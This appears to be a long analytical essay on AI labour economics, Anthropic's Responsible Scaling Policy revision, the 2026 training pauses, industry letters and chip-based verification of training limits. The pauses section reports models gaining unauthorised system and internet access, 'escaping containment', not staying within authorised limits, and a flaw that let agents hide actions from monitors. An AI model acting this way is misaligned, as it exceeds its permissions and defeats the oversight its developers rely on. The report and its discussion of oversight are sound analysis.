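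The Mechanize argument has a gap too, because whether replacing a worker pays depends on the cost of mistakes. Suppose an AI system working alone makes a mistake in a share p of jobs, each mistake costs L, and a person who checks the work catches a share f of the mistakes at a cost of w per job. The person is worth paying as long as

f × p × L > w

Suppose a system fails in 10% of jobs, each mistake costs $200, and a human checker catches 80% of mistakes. Checking then saves $16 a job, well above its $5 cost. If the failure rate drops to 1%, checking saves only $1.60 a job and the employer drops the checker. The Mechanize founders are in effect betting that failure rates will become very low almost everywhere. Assistive tools can strengthen the case for keeping a checker by making checking cheaper or more thorough. Where a mistake can kill someone, the potential loss is so large that the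 checker may stay for a long time.

Customer service provides some evidence, because companies have tried both approaches. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 support workers and reported in 2025 that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15% on average, and by about twice that for the less experienced. The payments company Klarna tried replacement. It announced in 2024 that its AI was doing the work of 700 people, but in 2025 its chief executive said that quality had suffered, and it began recruiting people again. That could be a lasting limit or just the limit of the models available in 2024.

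Anthropic found that users handed Claude a task, instead of working through it with the model, in 43% of conversations in its first report of 2025, 49% that August and 45% in November. Among businesses that had connected Claude to their own software, the figure was 77%. Handing over a task falls far short of automating a job, but businesses evidently delegate more readily than individuals do.

Agents have also improved since Drago wrote in 2025 that people were already getting value from assistive tools while agents were still "stumbling". By August 2026, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) credited coding and other agent tasks with lifting Anthropic's annual revenue rate above $65 billion in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*. They also judged two Chinese open-weight models capable of many of the same tasks. These findings support Mechanize's argument about demand, but they also support Drago's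 case for cheap models that small businesses control. Mozilla's technology chief told Axios that cheaper models were good enough for many routine tasks and could cost up to 50 times less.

To settle the dispute, researchers would have to compare people alone, people with AI, and AI alone in the same occupation through several generations of models. In chess, people working with computers could beat the best computers in the mid-2000s, but the programs later improved so much that the human partner added almost nothing. If most jobs turn out like chess, the Mechanize founders are right about the form and only the timing is uncertain. If assisted workers keep their lead in jobs where errors are expensive or customers want a person, both forms will survive. Governments can also require a person, as they do with airliners, which need two pilots even though many can land themselves. A country that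 did this across its whole economy would have to accept a disadvantage in competing with countries that didn't.

### How much was fixed

Some form of powerful AI seems very hard to avoid as long as computing keeps getting cheaper and governments and companies remain free to use it. Its timing was less certain. Without video games or OpenAI's gamble, large language models might have arrived five or ten years later, though no one can estimate the delay with confidence.

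Which company led AI development depended most on particular people. Google, which published the Transformer, would probably also have built the first famous chatbot if a few researchers had stayed there in 2015.

Neural networks on highly parallel chips were a likely outcome, because many researchers had reached the main ideas independently and the chips had other customers. Transformers that learn mainly from human text are less certain to remain dominant, and Sutton expects their dominance to end. Whether AI mainly replaces workers or assists them depends partly on decisions that employers, researchers and governments have yet to make.

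## Which AI decisions does competition narrow?

Eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published an open letter. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, an announcement from Mila, Bengio's research institute in Quebec, quotes the letter's warning of an "out-of-control race". The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explained that the pause would apply only to a very small group of developers and would not affect other AI research or existing products.

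Six months later, MIT Technology Review's *Six months on from the pause letter* (2023) reported that the pause "didn't happen, obviously".

In hindsight, OpenAI could have paused without losing its lead, since GPT-4 stayed at the top of Epoch AI's index for 352 days, nearly twice the length of the proposed pause. But nobody knew in March 2023 how long that lead would last, and the pause would have restricted OpenAI the most, because its rivals could have kept training until they reached GPT-4's level. Sam Altman said that April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, so for a while the company was doing part of what the letter asked, for its own reasons.

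In 2025 the institute went further and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatures for the call, but no government adopted the prohibition.

### A promise to pause, and its end

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. According to the original wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the scheme "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fall behind.

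Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026, in a revision that Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the policy's most significant update yet. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates recommendations for the whole industry from what Anthropic will do by itself. The company's own plans centre on a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside review. An appendix covers commitments that relate to competitors, and it remains in *Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July. Anthropic (2026) said the change was meant to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent.

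The company also gave competition as a reason. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes part of the argument that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others continued. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

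*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post accompanying the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise the old policy, and had said it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. The post accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it had irrevocably committed itself. A critic replied on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the company had done so.

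Both accounts can be true, and together they show that such a promise protects against competitive pressure only if the company can't withdraw it when the pressure rises. The episode is the clearest case since 2023 of competition narrowing a decision, because a company that wanted to be able to stop cited its rivals as a reason not to promise that it would. The usual caution about builders' testimony applies, since the argument also freed Anthropic from a burdensome obligation.

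### The pauses of 2026

Within months both Anthropic and OpenAI had stopped some of their training anyway. Most of these pauses followed incidents in which models being tested or trained gained access to computer systems they were not supposed to reach. The companies' accounts are Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and two OpenAI posts, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). These accounts mainly concern reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks.

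Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) describes another case, in which OpenAI gave up its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October.

| Company and date | Trigger | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Training tasks were multiplying faster than staff could check them | Changes to those tasks | About a month |
| Anthropic, after July | Three incidents during outside security tests | Outside cyber tests of unreleased models, and the riskier training tasks | Several weeks, with some tasks still suspended on 31 August |
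| OpenAI, summer | An incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, and signs that its Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest planned run |
| OpenAI, 20 September | A research model gained limited internet access | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days |
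| OpenAI, late September | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests | The public release planned for October | No new date in the September report |

OpenAI said in August that it had paused because its standards for monitoring, alignment and security had to stay ahead of the risks. It said the stricter standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". During the pause, the company continued smaller-scale training and gave safety work priority in moving to more secure systems. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) had announced on 7 August that the company couldn't rule out a "critical" level of hacking ability in Astra. OpenAI began releasing the model 27 days later, on 3 September, with its most advanced hacking abilities available only to a small group of testers.

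Anthropic's suspension was also partial. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) equated it with OpenAI's, but Anthropic never said it had halted all training. It suspended training because the tests had relied on a single layer of protection when they needed several.

The spring measures are more interesting evidence because they came before the summer's incidents. Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks, which is a smaller sacrifice than stopping the training itself. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

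TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links the September pause to the incident of 20 September. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* gives 1 October as the restart date. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, says the company had strengthened its defences and had its own models attack them. Earlier in the year, the outside groups METR and Redwood Research had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the groups had not verified this.

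Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 two days into OpenAI's 11-day pause in September (Reuters, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026), and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon the day before OpenAI restarted (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, 2026). Both companies must have done most of the training before the pause began, so the launches don't show that any rival used the pause to gain on OpenAI. No public record shows how fast each company was training at the time, so outsiders can't tell whether the pauses set OpenAI back relative to its rivals.

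### Asking for a brake

On 28 July employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at the start, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. By the time Willison wrote about it, 1,324 people had signed, including Amodei, his Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki.

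They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, meaning the use of AI to build better AI. Zvi's sympathetic commentary, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they were asking for preparation to coordinate, not for anyone to slow down yet. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they reasoned that no single company or country can slow things down alone. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague.

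The signers were much closer to the decisions than those of the 2023 letter, and they asked for much less. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) offers an explanation in its title. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. But Fudenberg and Koh's model also has a middle case, in which companies could hold back together if each were confident that the others would.

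Anthropic's August post distinguishes pacing within a company, which means putting safety ahead of speed when the two conflict, from pacing across the field. A company can do the first alone, but the second needs governments and industry to act together. Anthropic wanted a "lawful, verifiable, effective" mechanism for pacing across the field. The word "lawful" probably refers to competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less. The light-bulb makers' cartel hurt its customers, and a court could see a private agreement to delay better AI models in much the same way.

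In January, Amodei called even a substantial slowdown untenable. In June he complained about the speed of governments in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. On 12 September he published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed outside evaluators working within AI companies, industry-wide coordination, and international cooperation.

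Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Altman agreed the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators too. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he pointed to a delay at his own company, which is an argument for leaving pacing to each company. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, sounded less relaxed, however. He wrote in an essay of 22 November, quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, that researchers would have to depart from the "default path" for people to keep control.

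So two rivals quickly matched each other on inspection, while neither promised to train more slowly.

### What governments have done

President Trump has rejected a general slowdown in AI. The Associated Press' *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) reports that he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". At a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen in November, he again opposed international rules to "control or stifle" AI, but added that "we have to watch it".

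His administration has still slowed particular models. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers, after officials found that it had similar capabilities. In both cases, the government's decision overrode the commercial pressure to release. An administration that opposes slowing AI in principle may still do so when it sees a threat to national security.

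On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord covering internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards. Under the accord, the companies "self-police" their AI development (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). It is voluntary, so a company that falls behind can leave when the accord matters most.

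California, New York and the European Union have binding AI laws. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* asked the state to go further and require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation, when OpenAI's own incidents had happened. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The EU requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but in July 2026 it postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028.

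None of these laws limits how fast a company may train AI models, but they do make competitors in the same market bear some of the same costs. Some legislators want much stricter rules. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, responded to Wang's essay by calling for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

The United States and China have also begun to talk about AI. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported exchanges on the subject during trade negotiations in September. Later that week, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a formal dialogue. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the two sides would meet by November. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reported that Beijing responded favourably.

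*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying in November that he expected the dialogue to include a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents and an exchange of methods for testing models before release. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that the two sides planned to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen. The presidents met there, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but according to VOA no written statement contained this. It is unclear whether the dialogue has held a formal session.

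None of Bessent's aims is to limit development. A warning channel could still slightly reduce the pressure to race if it stops one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack.

### Four decisions under pressure

Competition narrows choices most when coming first brings a large and lasting advantage, capable rivals are numerous and secretive, and catching up is slow. AI companies clearly have many rivals, who can see each other's releases but not each other's training. Catching up takes months, much less time than the Soviet Union needed to build a bomb after the United States did. It is uncertain how large an advantage the first company would gain and how long it would last.

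**Whether to train.** By Epoch AI's figures, recent models have kept the lead for a median of about seven weeks. An 11-day pause is about a fifth of that, and a two-week pause is less than a third. The six-month pause requested in the 2023 letter would be nearly four times as long. These proportions fit what the companies did and what Anthropic declined to promise. A company can stop for a few weeks and return to the front of the field, but it has little hope of doing so after a pause that ends only when somebody solves a hard technical problem.

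Competition leaves a single company little room to give up frontier training altogether, because one that did would probably lose its customers and researchers to companies that continued.

Competition leaves companies more freedom over when to release a model than over training. A company that withholds a finished model loses sales, but it can still use the model for its own research, and rivals can't train their models on its outputs. Withholding a release may therefore protect a technical lead. Seven weeks of lost sales hurt a company with large bills for chips, but it can recover from them. Internal use makes delay commercially attractive, but it also weakens delay as a safety measure, because a model used only inside the company can still cause harm. Several of the incidents of 2026 involved models that no customer had ever used.

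**How much to spend on safety.** The race model applies most directly to this decision, since it assumes that precautions slow a team down. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing it monitors. Suppose a company paid that overhead on all its computing, and its computing tripled every year. Its useful computing would then lag by

ln(1.2) / ln(3) ≈ 0.17 years

or two months. That is slightly longer than the median lead. If the monitoring covered only half of the company's computing, the lag would be about one month.

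If the overhead stays constant, however, so does the lag, and a company could keep paying for years without falling further behind. Some of the money also buys things that customers want, such as agents that don't damage their systems. Competition mostly reduces safety spending rather than preventing it, and a law requiring every large developer to monitor its training would remove much of the disadvantage. Granting OpenAI's request to California would improve safety and also make its rivals bear the same costs.

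Of the four decisions, **whether to accept outside inspection** is the one that commercial rivalry narrows least. An evaluator inside a company uses little computing power and need not tell competitors how the models work. The main drawbacks are the staff time required, the risk of leaks and the chance of embarrassment. OpenAI let METR and Redwood look for weaknesses and publish what they found, and Anthropic has planned for METR to review its incidents independently. A leading company can even gain from inspection if evaluators assure it that its rival is not racing in secret.

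Inspection between states is much harder. An evaluator from another government might learn how to copy the models, or where to aim a cyberattack.

### What the chip supply makes possible

An agreement to limit training needs something that outsiders can count. Advanced chips are the best candidate because few companies can make them. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest patterns on silicon. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the leading chips, and three companies in South Korea and the United States make nearly all the fast memory they use.

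A handful of governments could therefore require a record of every advanced AI chip as it left the factory, and ask its owner to report its location. The American plan of 1946 would have put the world's uranium mines under an international authority for much the same reason. Uranium deposits are scattered across many countries, while the best chip-making machines come from one firm. The United States could also sell more chips to China in return for inspections, much like the exchange in the nuclear treaty.

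That offer weakens as China learns to make better chips itself, or if it can buy them without accepting limits. Washington already licenses some sales of Nvidia's H200. Companies around the world also own many chips that have never been registered.

If governments agreed to limit the training of any one model to 10²⁶ operations, a chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 7,900 years to reach the limit. A hundred thousand such chips would need 29 days. With their cooling, they might draw around 150 megawatts, and a site of that size is very hard to hide from satellites and electricity companies. Five thousand chips would take 19 months, but they would be easier to hide because they might draw only seven or eight megawatts, no more than a large factory.

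The nineteen-month delay would give less protection over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If the amount needed fell by two-thirds every year, the hidden site could do the equivalent work in nine weeks by the third year. The limit would have to keep falling, and at some point inspectors would be looking for machines that many ordinary businesses own.

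In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check the large sites. Chips would occasionally save a record of the model during training, and inspectors would later repeat small parts of the declared run to see whether the results matched. If a developer had falsified 10 of 1,000 parts and the inspectors repeated 200 at random, they would catch at least one about 89% of the time. The method works only for declared runs. It would also be harder to apply to reinforcement learning, because much of that training consists of the model attempting tasks, which looks a lot like serving customers.

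The incidents of 2026 give further reason to doubt checks on how models behave. METR and Redwood found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's own monitoring. Anthropic said in a later assessment of its incidents that its checks before release had not warned it of misalignment this severe. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that a model's written reasoning, which the monitors read, does not always accurately describe its motives. The developers cooperated with all these checks, and an inspector facing an unwilling government would have less information.

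Limits on the amount of training are easier to inspect, though, because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity use without understanding the model. A halt at large known sites is also easier to verify than a promise to train safely. Even so, a successful training run produces nothing like the explosion of a thermonuclear test, which Fermi and Rabi hoped in 1949 could be detected from abroad.

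### Two ways to read the pauses

The pauses are evidence that competition does not dictate every decision. OpenAI stopped valuable work when it had several close rivals, and it said the cost was great. It withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after tests, though no law required it to. Anthropic diverted engineers and froze part of its training system before any public scandal. In the 2013 race model, a company level with its rivals has no room for precautions, but these companies had some room.

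The opposite reading starts from how little the companies gave up. Their firmest pauses in training lasted two weeks or less and covered only part of their work. Both companies acted mostly after something had gone wrong, when carrying on could have brought lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation, so the pauses may even have been good business. Anthropic had dropped its promise to stop, which would have applied before an accident, in February. But OpenAI kept a rule that a model with critical hacking abilities needs stronger safeguards during development, and signs that Astra might have such abilities were one reason for its August pause.

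The second reading explains the pattern somewhat better, especially why Anthropic paused for weeks but refused to promise an open-ended pause. But a short pause does not prove that rivals forced a company to restart, because the engineers may have finished the repairs. OpenAI says that is what happened in September, and there is too little outside evidence to confirm or refute it.

Several kinds of evidence would help to separate them:

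- Companies could publish the conditions for restarting before they pause, and let outsiders decide whether they have met them. A restart that came early, just after a rival's launch, would point to competition.
- Records of the computing that each developer used in the weeks around a pause would show whether its rivals sped up and how much it lost.
- A company might stop because of a forecast or a failed test, with no incident to embarrass it. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest, but the summer's incidents had already put OpenAI under scrutiny. A similar decision in a quiet year would be stronger evidence of freedom.
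- Pauses by companies with a long lead could be compared with pauses by companies that were level with a rival. If competition sets the length, the leaders should stop for longer.
- A binding agreement would be the most direct test. If companies held back for months once their rivals had to do the same, competition had been the main constraint. If they still restarted after two weeks, the more likely explanation would be that they thought two weeks was enough.
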